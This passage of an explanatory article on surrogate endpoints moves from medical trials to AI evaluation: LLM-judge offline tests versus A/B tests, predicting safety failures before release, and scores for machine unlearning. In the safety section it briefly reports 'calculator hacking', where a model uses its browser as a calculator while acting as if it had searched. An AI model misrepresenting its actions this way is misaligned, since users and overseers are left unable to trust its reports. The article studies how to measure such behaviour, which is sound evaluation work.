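| Good outcomes among patients with a good surrogate | 80% | 60% |
| Good outcomes among patients with a bad surrogate | 40% | 20% |
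| Good outcomes overall | 56% | 44% |

The last row is a weighted average of the two rows above it:

$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.56$$

$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

In both groups, patients with a good surrogate do 40 points better than the rest, so a researcher who checked only the correlation would wrongly think the surrogate was excellent. If the treatment worked only through the surrogate, good outcomes would rise by 8 points, to 64 per cent. But treated patients do 20 points worse than controls with the same surrogate value, so good outcomes fall by 12 points overall. The proportion explained is (−12 + 20)/(−12), or about −0.67.

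Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named the paradox and showed that it can occur even when a surrogate satisfies the formal definitions that statisticians had proposed by then. In 2013, the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele sorted its causes into three types.

One cause is a direct effect, meaning an effect on the target outcome that does not pass through the surrogate. The simplest reading of the table is that the treatment helps by improving the surrogate but also does unrelated damage to everyone who takes it.

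A surrogate can also fail because of confounding, where a third trait influences both the surrogate and the outcome, as patients' underlying health probably did in the epoetin trial. If raising such a surrogate is itself harmful, a treatment that raises it can increase deaths even if it has no separate side effect.

The paradox can also occur when a treatment improves the surrogate in patients whose outcomes do not depend on it and worsens it in patients whose outcomes do, a difference that averages hide. Suppose that, in every hundred patients, a treatment turns a bad surrogate good in 30 and a good surrogate bad in 10. The surrogate makes no difference to the outcome for the 30, but the 10 stay well only if their surrogate is good. The share of patients with a good surrogate rises by 20 percentage points, while the share with a good outcome falls by 10. This happens even though the treatment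 has no direct effect on the outcome and a good surrogate never harms anyone.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and that researchers can test using observed data alone. But *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* notes that a surrogate can pass the standard validation tests in either of the field's two main frameworks and still produce the paradox.

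### Principal stratification

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way to avoid comparing different kinds of patient. They sorted patients by two potential surrogate values, one with treatment and one without, although researchers can observe only one of the two for each patient in a trial. If the surrogate is either good or bad and the treatment never makes it worse, there are three groups, called principal strata: patients whose surrogate would be good either way, those whose surrogate would be bad either way, and those whose surrogate the treatment improves.

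Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain the two requirements that Frangakis and Rubin placed on a valid surrogate. The first, causal necessity, is that the treatment may affect the target outcome only in patients whose surrogate it changes. The second is that the surrogate predicts the target outcome well in a future study that measures only the surrogate. A surrogate that meets a formal version of causal necessity is called a principal surrogate.

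The numbers from the surrogate paradox show why no trial can check causal necessity. The table below gives two accounts of what might have happened to 100 patients. Each cell gives the number of patients who would have good outcomes without the treatment, then the number who would with it.

| Principal stratum | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate good either way (40 patients) | 32 → 24 | 32 → 32 |
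| Surrogate improved by the treatment (20 patients) | 8 → 12 | 16 → 4 |
| Surrogate bad either way (40 patients) | 16 → 8 | 8 → 8 |
| All patients | 56 → 44 | 56 → 44 |

In account A, the treatment helps the 20 patients whose surrogate improves but harms the 80 whose surrogate does not change, so causal necessity fails. In account B, the treatment harms many of the 20 and has no effect on the 80, so causal necessity holds.

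Both accounts match the earlier table exactly. In the control group, for example, the patients with a bad surrogate are the 40 whose surrogate is always bad and the 20 whose surrogate the treatment would have improved. Twenty-four of these 60 have good outcomes in either account (16 + 8 or 8 + 16), and the trial cannot show which patients belong to which stratum, however many it enrolls. It cannot fully verify even the assumption that the treatment never worsens the surrogate.

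Account B also shows that causal necessity does not prevent the paradox, since overall outcomes get worse there too. Under causal necessity, the treatment affects only patients whose surrogate changes, but that effect can be harmful.

Many other definitions have the same problem. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, point out that researchers cannot determine most proposed surrogacy criteria from data. For example, even infinitely many randomised trials would not reveal the correlation between a treatment's effects on S and on T in the same individual. Principal stratification remains useful for stating assumptions, but for evidence that a surrogate will work in the next trial, researchers need something they can observe.

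### Evidence from many trials

Randomisation lets a trial estimate the average effect of a treatment on both the surrogate and the target outcome, but one pair of averages isn't enough to validate the surrogate. In the eyesight trial, the ratio of the effect on the target outcome to the effect on the surrogate was 0.94. Molenberghs compares using this ratio as a conversion rate to fitting a line through the origin and a single point. Margueritte and colleagues similarly object that, under mild assumptions, a researcher can rescale any measurement that the treatment affects until the average effect on it matches the effect on the target outcome. A match in one trial is therefore almost no evidence that a surrogate is valid.

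Buyse, Molenberghs and other statisticians developed an approach that uses many trials. For each trial i, they estimate the effect on the surrogate, α_i, and the effect on the target outcome, β_i, and plot the pair as one point. If the points lie close to a line, researchers can use the line to predict β in a new trial from α alone. The trial-level R² measures how close they lie. In the simplest version, it is the share of the variation in β_i across trials that α_i accounts for, from 0 (no help) to 1 (perfect prediction). When the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the target in this way, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy. Schultzberg proves that trial-level surrogacy neither implies unit-level surrogacy nor follows from it.

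*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) compares two surrogates in breast cancer. One is pathological complete response, meaning that drug treatment before surgery has left no detectable invasive tumour. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a much lower hazard of later events such as recurrence or death than those without (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet knowing how far a drug raised the rate of complete response gave almost no information about how far it would reduce later events (trial-level R² 0.03, confidence interval 0 to 0.25).

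The other surrogate is disease-free survival after surgery in patients with HER2-positive breast cancer. It predicted survival well in individual patients and had a trial-level R² of 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) across eight trials, after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. It can also shorten trials by years, because a fifth of these patients relapse or die of the disease within about six years, but it takes about 13 years for a fifth to die.

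Some researchers argued that complete response should still count as a surrogate because the association in individual patients was so strong. They pointed out that there were only 12 trials, that the treatments differed widely and that the patients had several subtypes of the disease. Buyse and colleagues reply that such limitations cannot turn an association between patients into evidence about treatments. That seems correct, though the limitations are a reason to do a better study of trial-level surrogacy.

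How high R² must be depends on the decision. Suppose the effects of past treatments on the target outcome vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. In the best case, with very large trials and many of them, the variance that remains in a prediction is

$$(1 - R^2_{\text{trial}})\,\mathrm{Var}(\beta_i)$$

Without a surrogate, the standard deviation of the prediction error is 10 points. A surrogate with an R² of 0.9 reduces it to about 3 points, while one with an R² of 0.5 reduces it only to about 7.

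The surrogate threshold effect turns this uncertainty into a decision rule. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a benefit on the target outcome with stated confidence, usually 95 per cent. Suppose, in the same example, that each point of improvement in the surrogate predicts 0.8 points of improvement in the outcome. With an R² of 0.9, the prediction could be wrong by about 6 points either way, so the surrogate must improve by about 8 points for the whole interval to lie above zero. With an R² of 0.5, it must improve by about 17 points. If no plausible treatment could move the surrogate that far, the surrogate cannot show a benefit, even though it is correlated with the outcome.

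These thresholds are optimistic, because researchers have a limited number of past trials and estimate the new effect on the surrogate with some error. Molenberghs distinguishes versions of the threshold effect that include or ignore these errors. Often the main weakness is having too few trials. *Evaluation of surrogacy in the multi-trial setting based on information theory* reports simulations in which the true trial-level R² was 0.90. With five trials of 300 patients each, the typical confidence interval ran from 0.50 to nearly 1.

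Researchers sometimes get more points for the plot by splitting a trial's data by hospital. Molenberghs did this with the 36 centres of the eyesight trial and obtained a trial-level R² of 0.69 (0.52 to 0.86). But every centre tested the same drug, so the result cannot show whether the surrogate would work for a different drug.

A high R² can also go out of date. In 10 trials of advanced colorectal cancer with 1,744 patients, progression-free survival had an R² of 0.98 as a surrogate for overall survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that it fell because of changes in how doctors treat patients after a tumour starts to grow again. Patients in the older trials had few other options. Once effective second treatments were available, how long the first treatment held back the tumour had less influence on how long the patient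 lived. A surrogate can weaken this way even if the biology of the disease stays the same, because doctors respond to the surrogate itself.

### Carrying a surrogate to a new population

Prentice hoped that evidence supporting a surrogate in one comparison might carry over to related ones, for example from one mammography programme to another. But he described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about the concept, citing a large trial that reduced smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol without the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease.

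Recent work tries to state what must hold for the evidence to transfer. Margueritte and colleagues want to use existing records to construct a surrogate before an experiment starts, whether it is a clinical trial or an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions of a product to random groups of users. They rely on three assumptions:

- In the old data, patients who did and did not receive the treatment are comparable once researchers account for recorded background characteristics.
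- The treatment affects the outcome only through the measured surrogates, given those characteristics. This is Prentice's fourth criterion again.
- People with the same characteristics respond in the same way in the old population and the new one, both in how the treatment changes the surrogates and in how the surrogates relate to the outcome.

Under these assumptions, researchers can estimate from old data how well a candidate surrogate would track the treatment's effect in the new experiment. In simulations and in data from a real experiment, the best of the proposed methods produced surrogates that predicted this effect better than established methods did. But the approach depends heavily on the assumptions, and a single trial cannot establish the second one.

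Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, take a more cautious approach. Because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, they consider a wide range of relationships between the two potential outcomes, all consistent with the data, instead of assuming a convenient one. They then report how useful the surrogate would be in the worst case. A score near 1 means that the surrogate captures most of the variation in individual treatment effects even in that case. A score near zero means that the data are not enough to establish that the surrogate is valid, although it may be.

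The researchers tested the method on kidney disease, where doctors track how fast the kidneys filter blood. The surrogate was the change in filtration rate after 18 months, and the target outcome was the change after two years. The target population was 255 patients with advanced disease in a trial of low-protein diets. They learned the relationship between surrogate and outcome from three other trials in turn and adjusted for age, sex and two measures of kidney function.

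| Source trial | Patients | Worst-case score | Predicted effect on the two-year change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDRD-A (diet, moderate disease) | 584 | 0.28 | 2.34 |
| DAPA-CKD (dapagliflozin) | 4,041 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| ALTITUDE (aliskiren) | 8,150 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The effect measured directly in the target trial was 1.66. The prediction from DAPA-CKD was fairly close, while ALTITUDE, the largest source trial, supported no prediction. The scores have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, so the differences between them could partly be chance. Still, the result varied a lot even though the surrogate was an earlier reading of the same measurement. The method adjusts for differences between patients, but a diet and a drug may also affect the kidneys differently, and adjusting for age or sex cannot correct for that.

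A surrogate's strength can also vary within a population. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* proposes a procedure for finding the patient profiles for which a surrogate is strong enough to use, and applies it to two measures of blood sugar.

### Units and trials in AI evaluation

In most AI evaluations, the equivalent of a patient is a single prompt, task or conversation. When the target outcome concerns people, it may be a user. For unlearning, it can be a whole training run, because the definition of unlearning compares distributions of models. A trial is one change to a model, such as an update or a deletion of data, for which someone has measured the effects on both the surrogate and the target outcome.

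A test with 10,000 questions, given to a model before and after one update, has 10,000 units but counts as only one trial. Adding questions measures the effect of that update more precisely, but doesn't show whether the next update will follow the same relationship between surrogate and target. Repeating one unlearning method from ten random starting points also adds little, just as 36 centres testing one drug could not validate the surrogate for another. An evaluator needs to test different changes from the class of interest and measure the target outcome for each.

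Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can observe both of the surrogate values that define a principal stratum, by giving the same prompt to the model before and after a change. A model's answers are usually partly random, so this takes several answers per prompt. If evaluators can also measure the target outcome for each prompt, they can see whether the change did harm in cases where the surrogate stayed the same. They can't make this comparison for effects on users, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared with both versions over the same months.

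Like cancer doctors, developers react to surrogates. A team that sees a poor safety score will often keep adjusting the model until the score improves. Past changes that weren't tuned to raise the score may then be a poor guide to what the improved score means.

Transferring a surrogate to a new population may be harder in AI than in medicine. The method of Liu and colleagues requires the source trial to include the kinds of patient found in the target population. There is no such overlap when an evaluator validates a surrogate on small models and then applies it to a model more capable than any before it.

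## Offline tests in place of a live trial

A company that runs a chatbot may change it many times a year, by rewording its instructions, adding a search tool or replacing the language model. Randomised A/B tests can show whether a change helps users, but they are slow and need many users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at Meta in which each result takes seven days and a typical experiment settles only a handful of the comparisons teams want to make. A/B tests also expose people to a version that may be worse.

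Many teams therefore rely on offline tests, which they run before any user sees the change. The old and new versions answer the same tasks, and a second language model, the judge, usually grades the answers. Schultzberg asks when a team can ship a change on these grades alone. Here the A/B test is the ideal reference, and the change in the offline score is the surrogate. Companies can run the A/B test some of the time, so they can build the kind of record that statisticians use to validate surrogates across many drug trials.

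### Four meanings of a valid test

People who call an offline test valid may be making any of four claims, which Schultzberg separates by what they compare:

| Level | What it compares | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Output | single answers | the judge agrees with human graders |
| Cross-system | whole models | a benchmark ranks models as people do |
| Unit | users within one trial | the surrogate and the outcome, measured on the same users |
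| Trial | changes to the product | a record of past changes with both effects measured |

Developers usually check the output and cross-system levels, but neither check shows whether a change that raises the score will also help users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a video service that shows its members written reasons for each recommendation. The LLM judge agreed well with human graders and found few defects, but well-written explanations might still not help members. The company therefore ran a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, which found small benefits, such as a 0.2 per cent shift towards titles that members had not watched before.

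Unit-level surrogacy is hard to examine here because the offline test scores answers to stock tasks, while the live trial measures outcomes for users. Even establishing it would not settle whether the offline test can stand in for the live trial, as Schultzberg proves with two constructed examples.

In one, every change raises the surrogate by either 1 or 2 points, and each user's outcome depends on the surrogate alone, so unit-level surrogacy holds perfectly. But the strength and direction of that dependence vary from change to change. If change i raises the surrogate by δ_i, each extra point of surrogate adds c_i/δ_i to the outcome, where c_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The total effect on the outcome is then

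$$\frac{c_i}{\delta_i} \times \delta_i = c_i$$

Half of changes harm users when the surrogate rises by 1 point, and the share is the same when it rises by 2, so the offline result is no help in making the decision.

The other example reverses this. Each change adds as much to a user's surrogate as to their outcome, and each measurement has its own random noise. A change's effect on the surrogate therefore perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But a single user's surrogate is only a noisy reading of what the change did, so knowing which version that user had still helps to predict their outcome, and Prentice's fourth criterion fails in every trial.

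### A rule for shipping, rejecting or testing

Schultzberg's example is an imaginary AI agent that answers customer support tickets. The judge decides whether each sampled reply resolves the ticket correctly under company policy. The live outcome is the share of customers whose problem is solved without a handover to a human or a second contact within seven days. The company has records of 200 past changes. Their true effects on the offline score average 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2. Their true effects on the live outcome average 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about 43 per cent of changes make the product worse.

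The true trial-level R² is 0.6, but the company would not see that figure, because it has only estimates of each effect. The offline estimates have a standard error of 1 point and the live estimates one of 0.3. The share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between changes is

$$\frac{2^2}{2^2 + 1^2} = 0.8 \quad \text{(offline)}, \qquad \frac{0.3^2}{0.3^2 + 0.3^2} = 0.5 \quad \text{(live)}$$

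The squared correlation in the company's records therefore tends towards 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a team that relied on this figure might discard a useful test. The team can reduce this bias by subtracting the known sampling variance before calculating R². In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias, although individual estimates were still imprecise. When the true R² was 0.5 and the noise was as large as the real variation, the typical error was 0.17.

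With the corrected figures, and assuming that the effects follow a normal distribution, the company can predict the live effect of a new change from its offline result x. The covariance of the two true effects is √(0.6 × 4 × 0.09) ≈ 0.465. Dividing by the variance of the observed offline results, 4 + 1 = 5, gives a slope of 0.093:

$$\text{predicted live effect} = 0.05 + 0.093\,(x - 0.5)$$

The prediction has a standard deviation of √(0.09 − 0.465²/5) ≈ 0.216. To keep the risk of harm at or below 10 per cent, the prediction must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which is 0.277 points. Solving for x gives an offline gain of 2.94 points, which is the surrogate threshold effect for this company. By the same reasoning, the company can reject a change that scores below −3.02 with at most a 10 per cent chance of losing a real improvement. It runs an A/B test on any change that scores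 between these two thresholds.

Under this rule, the company ships 14 per cent of changes and rejects 6 per cent without an A/B test, so a surrogate with an R² of 0.6 eliminates only a fifth of its A/B tests. With an R² of 0.3, the shipping threshold rises to 4.84 points and fewer than 3 per cent of changes clear it. Halving the offline test's standard error lowers the original threshold to 2.36 points.

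The company also has to estimate the slope and variances from its own records. In simulations with a limit of 5 per cent harmful changes among those shipped, one in five rules based on 100 past changes exceeded the limit. With 400 past changes, 6 per cent of rules did.

### A judge that grades old and new answers differently

Random noise shrinks as the team adds tasks, but a judge's errors may not. Suppose the old version answers 63 per cent of tasks correctly and the new one 65 per cent, a real gain of 2 points. The judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and mistakenly accepts 5 per cent of wrong ones. The measured pass rates are:

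| | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 | 58.55% |
| New version, same judge accuracy | 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 | 60.25% |
| New version, judge accepts 87% of correct answers | 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 | 58.30% |

If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points instead of 2. This does little harm, because the same errors shrink every change's effect by the same factor, 0.85, and leave R² unaffected. But if the judge is three points less likely to recognise a correct answer in the new version's style, the real gain of 2 points becomes a measured loss of 0.25. In general,

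$$\text{measured effect} = 0.85 \times 2.0 - 0.03 \times 65 = 1.7 - 1.95 = -0.25$$

The number of tasks does not appear in this equation, so a longer test only brings the result closer to −0.25 and makes the team more confident that the change was harmful.

One known cause of a difference in the judge's accuracy between versions is self-preference, a language model's tendency to favour its own writing. Replacing the product's underlying model can trigger this bias, but a small rewording of the instructions would not, so the bias may differ between classes of change. Human graders have to label answers from both versions, because checking the judge on the old version alone would miss the bias. If the team knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most three points between versions, a measured loss of 0.25 points could reflect a true effect anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2.

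A three-point gap is small compared with the errors that judges make in actual use. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, tuned its judges against the majority verdict of three human analysts. After tuning, four judges agreed with the analysts on 73 to 89 per cent of test cases. The 89 per cent figure came from about 27 cases, far too few to detect a three-point difference between versions.

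### Mixing different kinds of change

A company short of records may be tempted to put all its past changes into one analysis. Schultzberg shows how badly this can go. Imagine two equally common classes of change. Effects in one class average −3 points on both the offline test and the live outcome, and in the other they average +3 on both. Within each class, both effects have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, so R² is zero. In the combined data, the gap between the classes adds 9 to each variance and creates a covariance of 9:

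$$R^2 = \frac{9^2}{(1+9)(1+9)} = 0.81$$

The offline score only shows which class a change belongs to, which the team already knew. It doesn't help the team choose between changes within a class. In a more realistic simulation, R² was 0.72 in one class, 0.02 in the other and 0.27 for the two combined. Under a shipping rule based on the combined data and a 5 per cent risk, about a tenth of the changes in the class with an R² of 0.02 were shipped, and 10.6 per cent of those did harm. Under a rule based on that class alone, every change would have gone to an A/B test.

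In a real case of this from Meta's records, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return within six hours, and used it to score each version's replies to 4,832 fixed cases. One batch of experiments included 22 comparisons between models from different capability tiers, all with a significant effect on live engagement. The classifier's score pointed in the wrong direction in all 22. A formula that combined the score with other facts known in advance, including the tier, gave the right direction in all 22. The researchers had fixed the formula before these experiments began. In the next batch, it again gave no predictions in the wrong direction, while the raw score gave 31.

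That improvement is impressive, but Li and colleagues traced it to the tier term, which does not depend on how users or the classifier respond to any reply. The company mostly needs help with comparisons within a tier, such as two versions of the same model's instructions. Of the 78 such comparisons in the second batch, the formula predicted a significant effect in 42 and was right in 25, while the other 17 showed no significant live effect. The raw score was right in 23 of its 40 predictions of a significant effect, so the formula's advantage could be chance. Li and colleagues recommend using the formula to choose which changes to A/B test, but not as an automatic launch rule. They also warn that engagement does not measure users' welfare, since a user may return because the first answer failed.

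### What other paired records have found

Schultzberg tried the whole method on public data from Upworthy, which randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. After he excluded tests with faulty randomisation or too few views, 183 remained, each supplying one change of headline. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise should have reduced R² only to about 68 per cent of its true value. Even after correction for this noise, R² was 0.023. The shipping threshold was 134 points on a test where the largest possible gain was 100, so the rule shipped nothing and sent every headline to an A/B test.

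The rule behaved as it should when the evidence is weak, but this was not a fair trial of AI judges, because the judge rated clarity and a headline that hides the point of a story may well attract more clicks. A judge that tried to predict clicks might have done better. The 183 changes also came from ten classes with 9 to 27 members each, too few to tell whether the score works for any one class. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) used the same archive to test whether language models could stand in for human readers. The models' raw responses recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on people, and calibrating them against human data recovered the rest. However, recovering an average effect is easier than predicting which individual changes will do harm.

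Microsoft's paper *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compares five offline benchmarks with the results of 20 A/B tests of a tool that suggests code as programmers type. None of the correlations it shows was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most comparisons included only eight to ten experiments, so a useful relationship could easily have gone undetected, but some of the patterns are still discouraging. Users dismissed more suggestions from versions with a higher total score on one benchmark, perhaps because those versions made more suggestions. The number of times a model made no suggestion had a weak positive correlation with how much suggested code users kept in the first phase of the project, but a weak negative one in the second.

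The same project shows what an offline test of a model can miss. Users dismissed 12 per cent more suggestions than before when the team put its final model into the product with no other changes, and 10 per cent fewer when the team also adjusted how the editor displayed suggestions. Neither figure is significant after correction for the dozen outcomes measured, but a test of the model alone would have given the same score in both cases. But the A/B tests missed faults such as code inserted in the wrong place, so the team built a 19-case offline test to catch them.

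Offline tests seem to have worked much better at Nubank. Gupta and colleagues plotted ten versions of an agent that helps customers find a missing bank card, and the versions with fewer failures on offline tests also had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. The plot supports a narrower claim than Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that offline testing reliably predicts success with customers. The starting version could only look up articles and pass customers to a human, and later versions gradually added card tracking and reissuing. Such large improvements would probably raise any sensible score. The plot does not show whether the offline test can predict the effect of one more small change to an agent that already works well.

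Nubank also used offline scores to drop unpromising versions before they reached customers, so the record is missing the changes that scored worst. Schultzberg shows that such selection can make a surrogate look better or worse than it is. In his example, a company had tested only changes with above-average offline results, and the remaining variation was smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. The estimated R² was 1, but the true value was 0.6.

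A later Nubank project tested agents on simulated customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between judges' scores on simulated and real conversations, across four versions of the card agent. With only four versions, the usual 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from −0.77 to 0.99. The comparison also used only judges' scores, not customer satisfaction, and the simulated customers were far wordier than real ones. Nubank used the simulation only to choose candidates for A/B tests, and a rough surrogate can be enough for that. After more than 16,000 simulated conversations with different models and settings, the company chose a combination that raised the share of customers helped without a human by 8.8 percentage points in a live test, with no significant change in satisfaction.

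### Failures after the rule goes into use

A surrogate that worked in the past can stop working, and a shipping rule makes this hard to notice. Once the support company adopts the rule, it runs A/B tests only on changes that score between −3.02 and +2.94. It never measures the live effect of changes it ships on their score alone, so its records would look the same whether 5 per cent or all of those changes were harmful.

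Schultzberg simulated a surrogate that weakens because developers tune their changes to it. The simulated company considered 150 changes in each round. From the seventh round, offline gains beyond 2 points came with worse live outcomes instead of better ones. The company kept shipping about 19 changes a round, of which roughly six (31 per cent) were harmful. Noise in the offline scores let some affected changes reach A/B tests, but a statistical monitor on those tests detected the problem in only 1.7 per cent of simulations.

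The remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that the rule would ship, using A/B tests. Because the sample is random, its results represent everything shipped, so the company can compare them with the rule's prediction, which in this example is an average gain of 0.38 points. When the company audited 40 per cent of these changes, it detected the problem in 96 per cent of simulations, typically three or four rounds after it began. Harmful changes shipped fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. An audit need not delay the release, since the company can keep a small group of users on the old version. But auditing reduces the savings. With 40 per cent audited, only about 8 per cent of all changes would ship without a live trial.

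Audits also protect against errors in the statistical model. No calculation on past data can prove Schultzberg's strongest assumption, that past and future changes come from the same population. Wrongly assuming that effects are normally distributed can also cause serious errors. When a fifth of the simulated changes came from a hidden group with a weaker link between score and outcome, the estimate of R² was nearly correct, yet 26 per cent of shipped changes were harmful, above the nominal limit of 10 per cent. If the judge grades the same conversations that supply the live outcome, the two estimates can also share random errors. With an error correlation of 0.5, a true R² of 0.6 appeared as 0.98.

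### Why safety outcomes are harder

A support company can measure its target outcome in every conversation, but serious safety failures are rare, so an A/B test needs far more data to detect a change in them. Suppose a harmful kind of reply occurs once in 100,000 conversations and an update doubles the rate. By the standard formula, a trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase needs about 2.4 million conversations in each group. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, it needs about 240 million. A record of 200 past changes would require 200 such trials. With smaller trials, noise would account for nearly all the variation in the live estimates, and their correlation with the surrogate's results would be close to zero however good the surrogate was. Companies also try not to release dangerous updates, so their records contain few examples of the changes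 a surrogate most needs to detect.

The closest thing to a track record for offline safety tests comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. Another model counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and the researchers compared these rates with the rates in real use after release. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

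This figure resembles the result of pooling different classes. It comes from 60 pairs of rates but only three releases, and some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every release. A forecast of no change could therefore also correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, the one release where the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing the outcomes, the simulation did not beat that forecast overall. It was more useful when rates did change, predicting the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time among misbehaviours whose real rate changed by at least half. On the types of harmful content where a comparison was possible, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for a standard set of difficult prompts.

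The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Old conversations can also mislead because users write different prompts once the model changes. For this reason, *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) argues that a fixed set of prompts cannot by itself predict the result of an A/B test. In OpenAI's data, the change in prompts mattered less than the differences in software. With a perfect copy of the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the releases were similar, and a model with new abilities could change users' requests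 much more.

This method, too, is likely to miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. A random audit after release has the same problem, and any such failure it finds has already caused harm.

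## Forgetting scores in place of a retrained model

The ideal way to test whether a model has unlearned some documents is to compare it with a model retrained without them, but developers usually don't have one. Most rely on forgetting scores, which they calculate mainly from the unlearned model's answers. Without the retrained model, they can't check whether these scores agree with the ideal test, whereas a company that tests a product change offline can sometimes run the live trial too and compare the results.

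Researchers design these scores on benchmarks small enough that retraining takes little compute. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a language model on all of them and then try to make it unlearn some. Because these authors appear in no other text, researchers can build the retrained model by repeating only the fine-tuning, without the authors in the forget set. Another benchmark, MUSE, uses news articles and copyrighted books. Its scores cover word-for-word copying, questions about the content, and signs that the model trained on the text. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combined these benchmarks in one software package and then tested the scores themselves.

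### Four scores for one invented fact

Suppose the forget set contains the question "Where was Ilva Marrent born?" with the answer "Ilva Marrent was born in the coastal town of Narvik." Marrent is an invented novelist, so a model can learn her birthplace only from this training data.

ROUGE measures how much a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. A common version takes the longest sequence of words that appears in both answers in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the correct answer. If the model replies that Marrent was born in the coastal town of Bergen, it matches nine of the correct answer's ten words and scores 0.9. If it replies only "Narvik", which is correct, it scores 0.1, so the model that has lost the fact gets the higher score. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, found this problem with invented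 biographies. A model that had memorised them named the right person in 62 per cent of its answers, and a model that had never seen them did so in none. A similar word-overlap score was 0.45 for the first model and 0.28 for the second.

The truth ratio uses the probabilities that the model assigns to answers, rather than the answer it writes. It compares a paraphrase of the correct answer with a wrong answer of similar form:

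$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{p(\text{right})}{p(\text{right}) + p(\text{wrong})}$$

If the model gives the Narvik answer a probability of 0.06 and the Bergen answer 0.02, the ratio is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. A model that has no information about Marrent should have a ratio near 0.5, depending on which town it generally assigns a higher probability.

TOFU's measure, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. It calculates a variant of the truth ratio for every forget question in both models and applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if half of the retrained model's ratios are below some value but only 30 per cent of the unlearned model's are, the largest gap is at least 0.2. Forget quality is the test's p-value, so higher is better. With 400 questions, a largest gap of 0.2 gives a p-value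 of about 0.0000002, and a gap of 0.05 gives about 0.7. But, as in the eyesight trial, a high p-value may mean only that the sample was small. A developer also can't calculate forget quality without a retrained model.

Extraction strength measures how much of the answer an evaluator has to supply before the model completes the rest exactly. If the answer has |y| words and the model needs the first k, then

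$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{|y|}$$

A model that can finish the sentence about Marrent after two words scores 0.8. A model that doesn't know the town can't finish it even after nine words, so it scores zero. Unlike ROUGE, extraction strength gives no credit for repeating the question. A related score, exact memorisation, is the share of words that the model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. (Both scores really count tokens.)

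Membership inference means guessing whether an item was in a model's training data. The simplest attack uses the model's loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so an attacker guesses that texts with unusually low loss were among them. To turn this into a forgetting score, an evaluator compares the model's losses on the forget set with its losses on similar texts it was not trained on. The score is the probability that a random text from the forget set has a lower loss than a random text from the other group. It should be 0.5 if the model has forgotten the forget set.

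A result far below 0.5 is also a failure. If unlearning makes the sentence about Marrent much less probable than similar sentences about unfamiliar authors, the attacker can identify it by its high loss. MUSE therefore compares the result with a retrained model's. Without a retrained model, the evaluator needs unseen texts that closely resemble the forget set. Dorna and colleagues could generate more fictitious authors with the same prompts, but a developer who has to make a model forget real news articles may find only later ones, which cover different events.

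### A test of the scores themselves

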